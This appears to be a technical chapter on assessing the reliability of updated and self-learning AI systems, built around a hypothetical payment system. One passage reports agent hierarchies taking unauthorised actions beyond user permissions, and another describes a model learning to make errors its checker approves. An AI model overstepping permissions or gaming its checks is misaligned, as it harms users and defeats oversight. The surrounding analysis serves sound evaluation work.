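Many safety rules require a new version to be no worse than the one before it. Littlewood and colleagues cite French railway law, which requires a change to leave safety "at least equivalent" to what it was before. In practice, such rules usually allow a margin, and the margins can compound. If each release may have a failure rate up to 10% higher than the last, the rate after ten releases may be about 2.6 times the original (1.1^10).

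A release that is worse by the full margin will rarely pass a good non-inferiority test, so drift is more likely to come from releases that are slightly worse. Suppose each new release makes one more wrong payment per 10,000 than its predecessor, and the company compares the two using a margin of 5 per 10,000 and 126,000 payments for each. Each release would pass about half the time. Ten approvals would raise the rate from 20 to 30 wrong payments per 10,000, even though every approved release was within the margin of its predecessor.

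Drug researchers call this bio-creep. Feng, Emerson and Simon studied it for medical software in *Approval policies for modifications to machine learning-based software as a medical device* (2021). In their simulations, a developer repeatedly proposed changes to an algorithm, and an automatic policy approved or rejected each one. Accuracy regularly deteriorated under simple policies that did not control the rate of errors over the whole series.

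The paper also proposes two policies that do control bad approvals. One limits their number, and the other limits the proportion of approvals that are bad. Under both policies, each test uses up part of the permitted chance of error, and a success restores some of it. The policies also use interim looks at the data and a fixed order of comparisons, in which a later comparison counts only if the earlier ones succeeded. In simulations, they controlled bad approvals and still approved most of the useful changes. The simulations assumed that the patients and the source of the data stayed the same, which would not hold for a payment system whose fraudsters adapt.

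A simpler remedy is to compare every release with both the original and its predecessor. If the margin is 5 wrong payments per 10,000 and A.1 makes 20, a release that makes more than 25 has at most a 2.5% chance of passing, however many approvals came before it. The company should limit how many candidates its engineers can submit, since about one in forty bad candidates would still be approved. It can also replace the baseline with a release that proves better, but not with one that merely passes as no worse.

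Comparing each release with the original requires a working copy of the original, which may be impossible to keep if an outside firm hosts the model and withdraws it. The original can also become too easy to beat. For example, the original release, A.1, may make 40 wrong payments per 10,000 when it runs on this year's invoices with last year's supplier records. A release that makes 30 would then look like an improvement, so the company also needs a fixed limit on the failure rate.

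### Approving a plan for changes

Medical regulators face the same problem when a manufacturer wants to retrain its software. In the United States, manufacturers bring many devices to market by showing that each is substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. That device may have qualified in the same way, so the approvals can form a long chain.

Since 2022, American law has also allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new application. The FDA's guidance for AI software, which it finalised in December 2024, asks for three things:

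- a description of the planned changes
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, including the data and the acceptance criteria
- an assessment of their benefits and risks

A plan for B might let the company retrain the first model every quarter on reviewed invoices, but not let the checker rewrite its own rules. Such a plan resembles the registered rule for changing B during a test, except that a regulator approves it and it covers normal use.

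The plan protects against gradual decline only if its acceptance criteria rule it out. A protocol that compares each retrained model only with the one it replaces still allows that decline. The law does stop the decline from passing to other devices, because a competitor that wants to show equivalence has to compare its device with the version that the FDA originally reviewed, before any changes under the plan.

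### Letting exposure grow with the evidence

The company can also limit the harm from a bad update by having the new release handle only a few payments at first and more as its record grows. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini worked out when this is justified in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (2022). They asked how likely a system is to get through the next stage of use without an accident. A developer can answer that much earlier than whether the system's long-run accident rate is low enough.

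Suppose the company is 90% confident that B.3 will practically never send money to a fraudster, and has no defensible view about the other 10%. A general result from Salako and Muhammad's *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) then gives the worst-case chance that B.3 makes at least one such error in the next stage.

| Size of the next stage, compared with all payments so far without such an error | Worst-case chance of an error in it |
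|---|---|
| Half as many | 1.6% |
| The same number | 2.6% |
| Nine times as many | 7.1% |
| No limit | 10% |

A stage's size matters only relative to the number of payments already made. After 1,000 payments without such an error, the company can release another 1,000 with a worst-case risk of 2.6%, then 2,000 more at the same risk, and then 4,000. The total risk across all stages can't exceed the 10% doubt that the company started with. The first stage has no record behind it, so its worst-case risk is the full 10%, and the company should keep its payments small or have clerks check them.

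For this question, the worst prior puts the 10% at an error rate of about 7 in 10,000 payments, high enough to make an error likely soon but low enough that none may have occurred so far. After 1,000 payments without an error, this prior gives a 2.6% risk of an error in the next 1,000. The prior behind the earlier requirements for B.3 would give only 0.9%, because it puts the 10% just above 1 in 10,000, which is the worst case for a claim about that rate. Salako and Muhammad stress that a prior is conservative only for a particular claim, and Zhao and colleagues show that reusing it for a different claim makes the answer too optimistic.

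The calculation also requires the release and the mix of invoices to stay the same across stages. A company that starts cautiously, with its most trusted suppliers, learns little about how B.3 will handle new ones. It should choose the early payments at random from the full mix, or run separate stages for each class of supplier. If engineers update B.3 halfway through, the count goes back to zero unless they can justify their confidence that the update made B.3 no worse.

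## Failures that components share

After replacing B's first model, the company might hope to avoid another long test by measuring the new model alone and combining the result with what it already knows about the checker. Engineers have long combined component figures this way. The usual calculation assumes that the components fail independently, but language models working on the same task often fail together.

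### Parts in series and in parallel

Parts are in series if the system fails whenever any one of them fails. If they fail independently with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the system works only when all of them work, so

P(system fails) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…

A system that needs all four of its steps to work fails on 3.9% of demands if each step fails independently on 1%. Parts are in parallel if the system fails only when all of them fail. If their failures are independent, the probabilities multiply, so two parallel parts that each fail on 1% of demands fail together on 0.01%.

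B's two models are in parallel for one kind of failure and in series for another. A wrong payment goes out only if the first model makes a mistake and the checker misses it. But either model can delay correct payments, so if the first model delays 1% of them and the checker 3%, about 4% will be late. Whether the checker makes B more reliable depends partly on whether the failure rule counts late payments.

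If two parallel parts each fail with probability *p*, and their failures have a correlation of ρ, they fail together with probability

p² + ρp(1 − p)

If two parts each fail on 1% of demands and their failures have a correlation of 0.1, both fail on about 0.11% of demands. That is eleven times the 0.01% obtained by multiplying their failure rates, which assumes independence. The relative error grows as failures become rarer. If each part fails on 0.1% of demands, the same correlation makes joint failures about a hundred times as common as they would be with independent parts.

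When parts are in series, a positive correlation between their failures lowers the system's failure rate, because the failures fall on fewer demands. The four steps above would fail on between 1% and 4% of demands, whatever the dependence between them. Multiplying therefore usually overestimates the failure rate for parts in series and underestimates it for parts in parallel.

A common shortcut for estimating shared failures uses the common-cause factor, β, the share of each part's failures that affect all the parallel parts at once. If each part fails with probability p, two parts fail together with probability βp + ((1 − β)p)². With p at 1% and β at 10%, that is about 0.11%. Adding more parts of the same kind can't bring the rate below βp, which is 0.1% here. The estimate is only as accurate as the value of β, which has to come from experience with similar parts.

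Suppose the company plants errors in old invoices and finds that B's checker misses 5% of them. If B's first model makes 20 mistakes in 10,000 payments, as A did, multiplying the two rates gives one wrong payment. B made 8 wrong payments, so the checker would have missed 40% of the first model's real mistakes. The planted errors were easier to spot than the mistakes a language model makes.

### Why separately written programs fail together

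In N-version programming, several teams each write a program from the same specification, and the system takes the majority answer. In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently. Without communicating with each other, 27 programmers from two universities each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. On a million random inputs, the programs failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

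The programmers shared a specification and similar university teaching, so the result may overstate how much failures would overlap between teams with more varied backgrounds. It also comes from a single programming problem. Hatton later argued that voting between versions can be worthwhile even if they don't fail independently.

Eckhardt and Lee showed why independence is unlikely even when the teams never speak to each other. Some inputs are hard for everyone, for example because the specification is ambiguous about them. Let θ be the probability that a newly written program fails on a given input. Two separately written programs both fail on that input with probability θ², and averaging over all inputs gives

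P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard. Suppose 2% of invoices are confusing enough that each program independently gets half of them wrong, and neither program makes mistakes on the rest. Each program then fails on 1% of invoices. Both fail on 0.5%, which is fifty times the 0.01% you get by multiplying their failure rates.

Littlewood and Miller extended the model to programs that teams write by deliberately different methods. Each method has its own hard inputs, so the variance in the formula becomes the covariance between the two methods' difficulties, which can be negative. If one program fails only on handwritten invoices and the other only on typed ones in foreign currencies, they never fail together. This is better than if they failed independently, but the company has to find methods whose weaknesses differ.

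In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI coding agents, using the original specification. They tried 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed an initial screen of 200 tests. On a million random inputs, two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with 115 expected if their failures were independent. Many of the programs made the same geometric mistake, calculating the circle through three points when the specification required the smallest circle that contains them.

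Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 inputs for a single program to 131 for a majority vote of three. But one program failed on 10,469 inputs, more than half of the single-program total, and without it the average would have been 173. The published counts also imply that about 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs. Voting removed errors that few programs made, but any group of three that included at least two of those programs still failed on the 419 inputs.

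*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger study, in which twelve models were asked to solve 224 programming problems in five languages, with three styles of prompt. A majority vote of five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all five programs came from the same model, the share was only 24%. Varying the style of prompt made almost no difference.

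### Errors that language models share

Different models also often make the same mistake. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions, and of 71 models to another 14,042. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time in the first set and 60% in the second. If they had picked wrong answers at random, they would have matched 13% and 33% of the time. More accurate models overlapped more, even when they came from different companies. Replacing both of B's models with better ones could therefore make their remaining errors more alike.

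These percentages matter for a system that compares answers, although they don't measure how often two models are both wrong. If B's two models misread an invoice and produce different account numbers, B can hold the payment, but if they produce the same wrong number, the comparison won't detect the error.

Shared errors can also make a majority vote less accurate than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, but the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, though with 15 models some of those answers were probably lucky guesses. Part of the vote's disadvantage comes from including weak models and giving them the same weight as strong ones.

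In test results, a mistake in the answer key looks the same as a mistake that every model makes. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions on which all 37 of its models were marked wrong and found that some of the agreement came from flaws in the test. Anyone who measures co-failure should therefore recheck the shared failures by hand.

For agents that carry out tasks, the clearest measurements come from Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*. They registered a test in which one agent hands its work to another, and ran 6,000 missions with each of three pairings. Fixed rules decided whether each agent had failed, so no model's judgement could create the overlap. Their counts give these figures:

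| Pairing | First agent fails | Second agent fails | Both fail | Both fail, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of one model | 39.4% | 37.2% | 36.3% | 14.6% |
| Different models, same vendor | 39.3% | 50.8% | 38.2% | 19.9% |
| Different models, different vendors | 37.9% | 36.9% | 33.1% | 14.0% |

When both agents ran the same model, both failed on 90% of the missions that at least one of them failed. When the first agent failed, the second succeeded 8% of the time, and using models from different vendors raised this only to 13%.

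The middle pairing is harder to interpret because its second agent was a weaker model that often failed alone. Those extra failures lower the share of failures that the agents have in common, even if the agents are no more independent. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore also used the odds ratio, which divides the odds that the second agent fails when the first fails by the odds that the second fails when the first succeeds. The ratio was about 780 for two copies of one model, 130 for different models from one vendor, and 110 for models from different vendors. Changing the model clearly reduced the association, but the difference between the last two ratios is within the margin of error.

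In a handoff, the second agent may fail because the first gave it bad work. This can't explain all of the overlap in failures, because in another arrangement two copies of a model worked without seeing each other's output, and both failed on about 83% of the missions where either did. But it probably explains much of it. When a stronger model, Grok 4.5, took the first step, the second agent failed on only 6% of missions. Grok failed on 33 of 1,901 missions, and the published rates imply that the second agent also failed on all 33. If the two agents' failures were independent, the expected number of shared failures would be two.

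Most of these figures come from missions that the agents failed nearly 40% of the time. The payment company shouldn't apply the 90% figure to a system that fails on 0.08% of payments, but it also has no reason to assume that its components fail independently.

### Whether more agents or a checker help

Extra agents can divide up a long task or catch each other's mistakes. But Pan and colleagues warn that a stage adding no new information only reprocesses what earlier stages had, and may lose some of it in the handoff. Such a stage may still help, because a model often fails to use information it already has, and a second pass may find what the first missed.

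*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compared single agents with multi-agent systems on questions that require several linked facts. Both had the same limit on reasoning tokens, the units of text a model generates while working out an answer. Single agents consistently matched or beat multi-agent systems across three model families. The finding may not extend to long tasks that need many tools or more material than one agent can handle at once.

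Equal budgets are hard to arrange. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) tested 260 configurations on six benchmarks and matched their reasoning at an average of about 4,800 tokens per trial, but its most heavily coordinated teams still took 44 turns per task, compared with about 7 for a single agent. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) argues that matching averages is too loose because it leaves individual tasks without a limit. It sets a limit for each task that covers every agent's output, including hidden reasoning and messages between agents.

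Whether a team of agents is more reliable than a single agent can also depend on which failures count. *MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested single agents and teams on 600 office tasks. Each task required the user's approval for some actions, such as issuing a payment the agent had prepared. In some teams, supervisors passed the work down through one, two or three levels. The table below shows the averages for five models. The last column is calculated from the other two, and gives a range because the averages don't show how often both outcomes occurred in the same task.

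| Design | Task completed | Unauthorised action | Completed without an unauthorised action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 85.1% | 0.4% | 84.6% to 85.1% |
| One level of supervision | 93.9% | 2.7% | 91.2% to 93.9% |
| Three levels | 98.6% | 19.8% | 78.8% to 80.2% |

The deepest hierarchy is best at completing tasks. But when a task must also stay within the user's permission, one level of supervision does better than a single agent, and three levels do worse than either.

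Depth may not be the only cause, because the deeper hierarchies also had more workers, handoffs and tool calls. The number of workers alone doesn't explain the result, since teams of eight equal agents took unauthorised actions in no more than 0.8% of tasks on average. Xu and colleagues found that more than 70% of the lost restrictions disappeared at the first handoff, regardless of how many levels followed. Further levels mainly gave more agents the chance to act without those restrictions.

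One kind of checker compared every proposed action with the user's original request instead of the instructions that had come down the hierarchy. This reduced unauthorised actions in every configuration and lowered completion by an average of only 1.6 percentage points. A version that passed the permissions from agent to agent blocked so much legitimate work that completion fell by up to 36 points.

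A checker that rereads a forged invoice receives the same false account number as the first model. If it instead compares the number with details the supplier confirmed by telephone, it has separate evidence and is much more likely to catch the forgery, even if it runs on the same model.

### Measuring the assembled system

Testing components separately can miss failures caused by combining them. In the hierarchies that Xu and colleagues tested, teams using only a strong model, GPT-5.6 Sol, took unauthorised actions in 1.0% of tasks, and teams using only a weaker one, GPT-5.4 Nano, did so in 9.4%. When Sol supervised Nano workers, the rate was 24.9%. Sol rarely violated the user's restrictions itself, but it often left them out when it delegated work, and the Nano workers, which never received them, often violated them.

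An assessor should therefore start from the whole system:

1. Run the assembled system on demands from its operational profile and count its failures. This count supports the claim.
2. For each demand, record which components failed, even if the system as a whole succeeded.
3. Compare the number of joint failures with the number expected under independence, and calculate an interval by resampling demands, or suppliers if failures cluster.
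4. Use the component figures to find causes and decide what to repair.

For B, the second step means having the checker read every invoice itself, including those the first model got right. Suppose that in 10,000 invoices the first model misreads 20, the checker misreads 25, and 8 of these are misread by both. If the failures were independent, the expected overlap would be only 20 × 25 / 10,000 = 0.05 invoices, so the models clearly tend to fail on the same invoices. The checker misses 40% of the first model's mistakes, but with only 20 mistakes the 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 64%. By the rule of three, to show that it misses fewer than 5%, the checker would have to catch all of 60 mistakes by the first model, which would take about 30,000 invoices to collect.

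With three or more components, the log has to record which components failed on each demand. Bhardwaj and colleagues constructed two three-component cases with the same success rates for every component and every pair, but all three components succeeded together 39% of the time in one case and 33% in the other. They also fitted a standard statistical model to data from the second case. Its nominal 95% lower bound on reliability was correct in 36% of trials with 250 missions but in only 1% with 2,000, because the bound converged on the wrong value as the data grew.

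A safer method is to find the lowest system reliability consistent with the measured overlaps. For four agents on 717 missions, the lower bound on how often all four succeed was 25% using results for single agents and pairs, and 41% when results for triples were added. All four actually succeeded on 53% of those missions, with an ordinary 95% interval starting at about 50%. If the company can run the whole system, counting its failures directly therefore supports a stronger claim from the same data.

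An older method is meant to avoid a full retest after one component changes. Wang and Tang, in *Addressing Components' Evolvement and Execution Behavior to Measure Component-Based Software Reliability*, estimate each component's reliability from its own failure record. They combine these estimates along each path that a demand can take through the program, then weight the paths by how often the program uses them. When engineers replace a component, they enter its new estimate and keep the others.

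To calculate a system's failure rate from those of its components after replacing one, we must assume that the components still interact as they did before, that a failure rate measured separately still holds inside the system, and that the probability of each path through the system is known and stays the same. These assumptions may be reasonable for a replacement sorting routine. They are doubtful for a language model whose output goes to a checker, because the checker receives the model's mistakes as input, and they are false if the components adapt to each other in use.

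Suppose B's new first model makes 10 mistakes in 10,000 payments instead of 20. If the checker still misses 40% of them, the calculation predicts 4 wrong payments instead of 8. But the 10 mistakes that the new model avoids may all be obvious ones that the checker was already catching. The remaining 10 would then include all 8 that the checker misses, and B would still make 8 wrong payments.

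## Components that learn from one another and from their own results

Replacing B's first model changed which mistakes reached the checker. If B's models learn during use, the mistakes that reach the checker can also change without anyone replacing a model.

### Parts that adapt to each other

Suppose B's first model makes mistakes on 1.6% of payments and the checker misses 5% of those mistakes, so B makes wrong payments at its usual rate of 0.08%. The company then lets the first model learn from the checker's verdicts. Some months later, the model makes mistakes on only 0.8% of payments, but the checker misses 30% of them. B's failure rate has tripled to 0.24%, higher than A's 0.2%.

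In 10,000 payments, the checker used to catch 152 mistakes and miss 8, but now it catches 56 and misses 24. The model has learned to avoid many of the mistakes that the checker catches, which would do no harm by itself. But it has also learned to make new mistakes that the checker approves, because the verdicts don't distinguish these from correct payments. For example, if the checker tends to approve any account number in B's memory, the model will learn to rely on the memory even when it is wrong.

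Sculley and colleagues at Google pointed out in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015) that a learned model combines its inputs, so a change in one can change how the model uses all the others. They called this "Changing Anything Changes Everything". B's two models are entangled in the same way, since each supplies part of what the other works from.

The company's ordinary records would suggest that B had improved, because the checker now rejects far fewer payments. Replaying the model's old mistakes would not reveal the problem either, since the checker still misses only 5% of those. Finding it requires auditing approved payments to see whether the checker misses a larger share of the model's current mistakes. Detecting a rise from 0.08% to 0.24% in the share of approved payments that are wrong takes about 9,800 audited payments before the change and as many after it.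 A second checker that the model never learns from costs less and can also give a warning. If it starts rejecting payments that the first checker approves, the model may have learned to satisfy the first checker instead of paying correctly.

To find out which part changed, the company can save copies of both parts in January and June and run all four combinations on the same invoices. If June's model does worse than January's when both work with January's checker, the model has probably learned which errors that checker misses. If June's model and checker do well together but badly with January's versions, they have come to depend on each other. The test covers only those two dates, so it doesn't show how the parts will change next.

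### Outputs that change the inputs

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of a hospital that predicts an illness to prevent it. If the hospital succeeds, the prediction looks wrong, and that result goes into the data for the next model.

People who want to get past a system adapt to it deliberately. Suppose fraudsters send the company 100 forged invoices a month, some from supposed new suppliers and some in the names of known ones. B can check only one group closely, and it catches 90% of the forgeries in that group and 50% in the other. Last month, 80 of the forgeries came from new suppliers, so B learns to check new suppliers closely. On last month's invoices, it would have missed only 80 × 0.1 + 20 × 0.5 = 18 forgeries. But the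 fraudsters respond by sending 80 of the next 100 in the names of known suppliers, and B misses 20 × 0.1 + 80 × 0.5 = 42. B then switches to known suppliers and the fraudsters switch back. As this repeats, B misses 42 forgeries every month, while the test on the previous month's invoices predicts 18.

B might do better by dividing its checks equally. If that caught 70% of the forgeries in each group, B would miss 30 a month whatever the fraudsters did. Training on last month's invoices would never lead B to this policy, because another policy would miss only 18 of the forgeries in those invoices.

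Earlier calculations reweighted test results to match the operational profile. Here the profile depends on the release, so the company needs the mix of invoices that will arrive *after* it installs B. Perdomo and colleagues' framework makes this dependence explicit. If θ is a model and D(θ) is the distribution of data that appears once θ is in use, the performative risk is

Risk(θ) = average loss of θ on data drawn from D(θ)

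Ordinary retraining instead chooses the model with the lowest loss on the data that the *current* model produced. A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces gives the same model again. Perdomo and colleagues work out when repeated retraining reaches a stable model. Roughly, the data must not respond too strongly to changes in the model, but the fraudsters in the example do.

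Retraining may also settle on a stable model with higher risk than the performative optimum, which is the model with the lowest risk once the data have changed in response to it. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) distinguishes between the two.

*Performative Prediction* (2023), a later review with the same main title, reports that when several models retrain at once, as B's two might, they also converge only under certain conditions. It describes a similar result for models that generate text or images and then train on their own output, which converge if the generated share of the new training data is small enough. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) cites studies in which models repeatedly trained on generated text lost parts of the original range of text. Because B's memory consists largely of its own past decisions, unusual but legitimate kinds of invoice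 could gradually disappear from it.

A sign of performative effects is that the mix of invoices shifts soon after each update and B repeatedly does worse in use than on recent data. Randomly splitting invoices between A and B would miss part of the effect. If fraudsters can't tell which system will handle an invoice, both systems receive the same mix. Fraudsters also have little reason to study B if it handles only 5% of the invoices in a pilot. The company could instead introduce B in a random half of its countries. This measures B's performance after fraudsters adapt, provided each country has its own fraudsters and there are enough countries to average out their differences.

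### Interventions that hide outcomes

When a checker stops a payment, nobody sees what would have happened if the payment had gone through. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines the same problem in a driverless car. At each step, a safety monitor either allows the manoeuvre that the main software proposes or intervenes, for example by braking. If it allows the manoeuvre, the car's later sensor data usually show whether that was right. But if it brakes and no crash follows, the braking may have prevented a crash or may have been unnecessary.

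To decide which, someone has to reconstruct the missing outcome from data logged before the intervention. Terrosi and colleagues did this in a simulator by recording runs without the monitor and then replaying them with it. Schwall and colleagues started from real driving on public roads and simulated how the car would have continued, including how other road users might have reacted. Salako and Muhammad caution that the answer depends on the simulation and may not be definitive. Their own calculations assume that every label is correct.

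Payments are easier, because a clerk can ask the supplier whether the account number was right. If the clerk does this for 20 randomly chosen payments that the checker stopped and finds 15 wrong, the checker was right to stop somewhere between 51% and 91% of all the payments it stopped.

Learning makes hidden outcomes more harmful. If B's memory records results only for payments that went through, and B wrongly learns to hold invoices from a class of suppliers, it will never receive the evidence that would correct the error. One sign of this is that B holds more and more invoices from a group of suppliers while the number of known results for that group falls. Verifying a random share of held invoices and adding the answers to the memory fixes the problem for account numbers, but it doesn't show whether a bank would have stopped a wrong payment anyway. A car's engineers can't safely switch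 off the brakes on a random share of occasions, so they have to rely on reconstruction.

A log may record whether each of a monitor's decisions was correct, but not whether a failure was a false alarm or a missed danger. Salako and Muhammad calculated how this missing detail affects conservative Bayesian inference, which gives the lowest confidence consistent with the assessor's stated beliefs. Their assessor is initially 90% confident that the monitor fails on at most about 1 in 10 billion decisions, and wants 95% confidence in a looser limit.

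Knowing the type of failure makes no difference until the monitor fails. If it makes about 900 billion decisions without a failure, enough for 95% confidence in some limit, and then fails once, an assessor who knows the type of failure needs about 10 trillion further failure-free decisions to regain that confidence. That is roughly a thousand times as many as an assessor who doesn't know the type needs. The less detailed record therefore supports a much more optimistic claim, even though the method is meant to be cautious.

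This happens because a monitor that meets its goal might rarely fail, with nearly all of its failures being missed dangers. A false alarm would then be almost impossible, so a recorded false alarm is strong evidence that the monitor doesn't meet the goal. An assessor who knows only that a failure occurred, and not which kind, can't make that inference. If the stated beliefs allow a good monitor's false-alarm probability to be exactly zero, no amount of success after a false alarm can restore any confidence that the monitor meets the goal.

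When the failure types are missing, Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the confidence for every possible combination of types and reporting the lowest. Two failures, for example, could be two false alarms, two missed dangers, or one of each.

The thousandfold gap depends on reliability targets that Salako and Muhammad call illustrative, and on a belief that each type of failure could be as rare as 1 in 10^15 decisions. An assessor with good evidence that even the best monitors raise false alarms more often could state a higher minimum, which would make the gap smaller. But recording the type of failure takes little effort, so B's log should distinguish a wrong payment that went out from a correct payment that the checker held. The calculations apply only between significant updates, so more detailed logs do not solve the problem of a memory that keeps changing.

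### One deployment is one learning history

B's memory grew out of one sequence of invoices. Suppose the company could start B afresh many times, and the failure rates of the resulting systems averaged 0.1%, with a standard deviation of 0.08 percentage points between histories. The uncertainty in an estimate of that average has two parts, as it did for repeated runs of an agent's tasks:

variance = (variance between histories) / (number of histories) + (variance within a history) / (total number of payments)

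| Histories | Payments in each | Standard error, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 | 0.083 |
| 1 | 200,000 | 0.080 |
| 10 | 2,000 | 0.034 |
| 10 | 20,000 | 0.026 |

Observing ten times as many payments in a single history hardly improves the estimate, whereas dividing the same 20,000 payments among ten histories cuts the standard error by more than half. A company that treated its 20,000 payments as independent would calculate a standard error of 0.022 points, which is correct for this one deployment but nearly four times too small for a claim about the design.

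However, ten short histories of 2,000 payments show only how B performs early in its learning. The differences between histories may grow as each memory builds on its earlier entries, so the company needs a few long histories to check whether they do.

A thousand driverless cars that share one model and learn from their pooled experience count as one history, because anything the model learns wrongly affects every car. A hundred companies that share one copy of B's memory also count as one history. If the companies keep separate memories, they are closer to a hundred histories, though they all share any fault in the original models. If copies of B with separate memories give different answers to the same invoices, that is a sign that history matters.

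Even a very long failure-free record may come from a favourable period in a single history. Salako and Muhammad calculated the worst-case confidence that a failure rate is below 1% for an assessor who has some doubt that failures are independent. As the failure-free record grew, this confidence first rose and then fell towards zero.

### How much the results vary

Several recent experiments repeated the learning process. In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) gave web-browsing agents a written memory that was updated after every task, and ran each setting three times from the start. On 180 tasks on GitLab, a site for sharing code, the gap between the agent's best and worst runs was 4.4 percentage points without a memory and 7.8 points with a memory method called ReasoningBank. Across all task sets, the two memory methods they tested increased the spread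 between runs in 17 of 24 comparisons.

That evidence is weaker than it looks, because a standard deviation calculated from three runs is very imprecise. If memory had no effect on the spread, it would still appear to raise the standard deviation by more than half in about 31% of comparisons, or seven of the 24. Ye and colleagues found 11 such increases. All 24 comparisons also used the benchmarks' default task order. In their results for two shuffled orders, the spread increased in only 17 of 36 comparisons, about as many as chance would produce.

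Task order had a clearer effect. On WebArena, a set of 812 web tasks, the agent without a memory succeeded 54.8% of the time. ReasoningBank raised this to 56.3% in the default order, a difference that could be due to chance, but lowered it to 49.8% and 50.7% in the shuffled orders. The default order starts with easy tasks, so the agent's first lessons came mostly from successes. On a second benchmark, ReasoningBank did slightly better than no memory in all three orders, so the effect of order depends on the tasks.

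Ye and colleagues also read some of the memories and found a case where one early event shaped an agent's later behavior. When a map website failed to load, the agent estimated the distance with a formula for the shortest path over the Earth's surface. The estimate was occasionally close enough to count as correct, so the agent stored the formula as a strategy. The earlier this happened, the more often the agent used the formula in later tasks. B could learn a bad rule from one lucky payment in the same way.

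*AgentStream* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested five learning methods with three models on 50 tasks from each of six benchmarks, shuffling the task order three times. Most results varied by a few percentage points between orders, but one memory method with GPT-5.4 averaged 50% on telecom customer-service tasks with a spread of 36 points. If the outcomes of the 50 tasks were independent, chance would produce a standard deviation of at most about 7 points.

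Yan and colleagues found that learning agents did worse than the same model without learning in 44 of 135 comparisons. GPT-5.4 usually did worse with learning, and Gemini 3.1 Pro usually did better. The scores without learning appear to come from single runs, so in some of the 44 comparisons the model without learning may have scored high by chance. The comparisons are therefore better evidence that results vary than of how often learning does harm.

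Results varied less between runs in other experiments. *M⋆* (2026), which develops a separate memory program for each kind of task, repeated the whole process five times on each of three benchmarks. The standard deviation was never more than 10% of the average, and 14 of the 15 runs beat the best fixed alternative. In *When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026), a method called ACE improved the score on new office tasks from 38% to 42%, with a standard deviation of 2 points, the same as for an agent that learned nothing. All of those runs used the same data splits and starting point, so the spread leaves out some of the variation that different companies would see.

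*PAST-Bench* (2026) found average gains of 0.13 and 0.15 on its scoring scale for two self-improving assistants. The standard deviations over three runs were 0.04 and 0.06, so the result doesn't show which assistant learns better.

These experiments give no general figure for the spread between histories. Their agents also failed far more often than B does, so the company can't use the results to estimate the spread for a system that fails on 0.1% of payments. The assumed spread of 0.08 points could be too high or too low for B, and the company would have to run several histories to find out.

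### What each study design can estimate

| Design | What it estimates | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen snapshot | The failure rate of one saved state | What the system will learn next, or would have learned elsewhere |
| Random assignment with separate memories | The difference between A and B over the same period | How much that difference varies between histories |
| Alternating periods | The difference when only one system can run at a time | The difference without carry-over, if its effects last |
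| Replicated histories | The average for a design and the spread around it | How live users and fraudsters would respond |
| Change detection | Roughly when the failure rate changed | Why it changed, or which design is better |
| Limits on learning | Nothing by itself, but it keeps the system closer to the version tested | Whether the permitted changes are safe |

A precise score for one snapshot of a learning system is easy to misread because its standard error leaves out the variation between learning runs. *RecurSciBench* (2026) reports that a research agent scored 0.509 after improving itself, with a standard error of 0.0035, which comes from repeated tests of the improved agent. Another round of self-improvement from the same starting point could have produced a quite different score.

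With random assignment, A and B need separate memories. Otherwise, each one's lessons and mistakes will also affect the other's results, making the two look more alike. The company should assign whole suppliers instead of single invoices so that everything B learns about a supplier affects only B's side, although each side will still have only one history.

When both systems have to use the same supplier records, the company may prefer to alternate them weekly. The problem is carry-over, in which one system's week affects the next. Suppose A alone would make 20 wrong payments per 10,000 and B would make 8, but 30% of the failures each system causes occur in the other's week, through errors left in the records. The company would then count 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 8 = 16.4 for A and 11.6 for B, a difference of 4.8 instead of 12.

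Leaving out the first day or two of each week removes carry-over that fades quickly, but a wrong account number may stay in the records for months. If the company chooses the order of the weeks at random, some weeks will follow a week of the same system, and the company can estimate the carry-over from one week to the next by comparing them with weeks that follow a different system.

To replicate histories, the company can start ten copies of B with empty memories, feed each the old invoices in a different order, and then test the frozen copies on the same new invoices. Each order has to be realistic. For example, an invoice shouldn't arrive before the supplier has opened the account it names. Repetition need not be expensive, since Ye and colleagues spent about $25 on each run of 812 web tasks. *ERRAND* (2026), a study of how agents maintain their memories, is a good example to follow. It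 set its numbers of repeats, from three to twenty, in advance and gave both versions in a comparison the same simulated world. It bases its claims on the differences across those pairs rather than on any single run.

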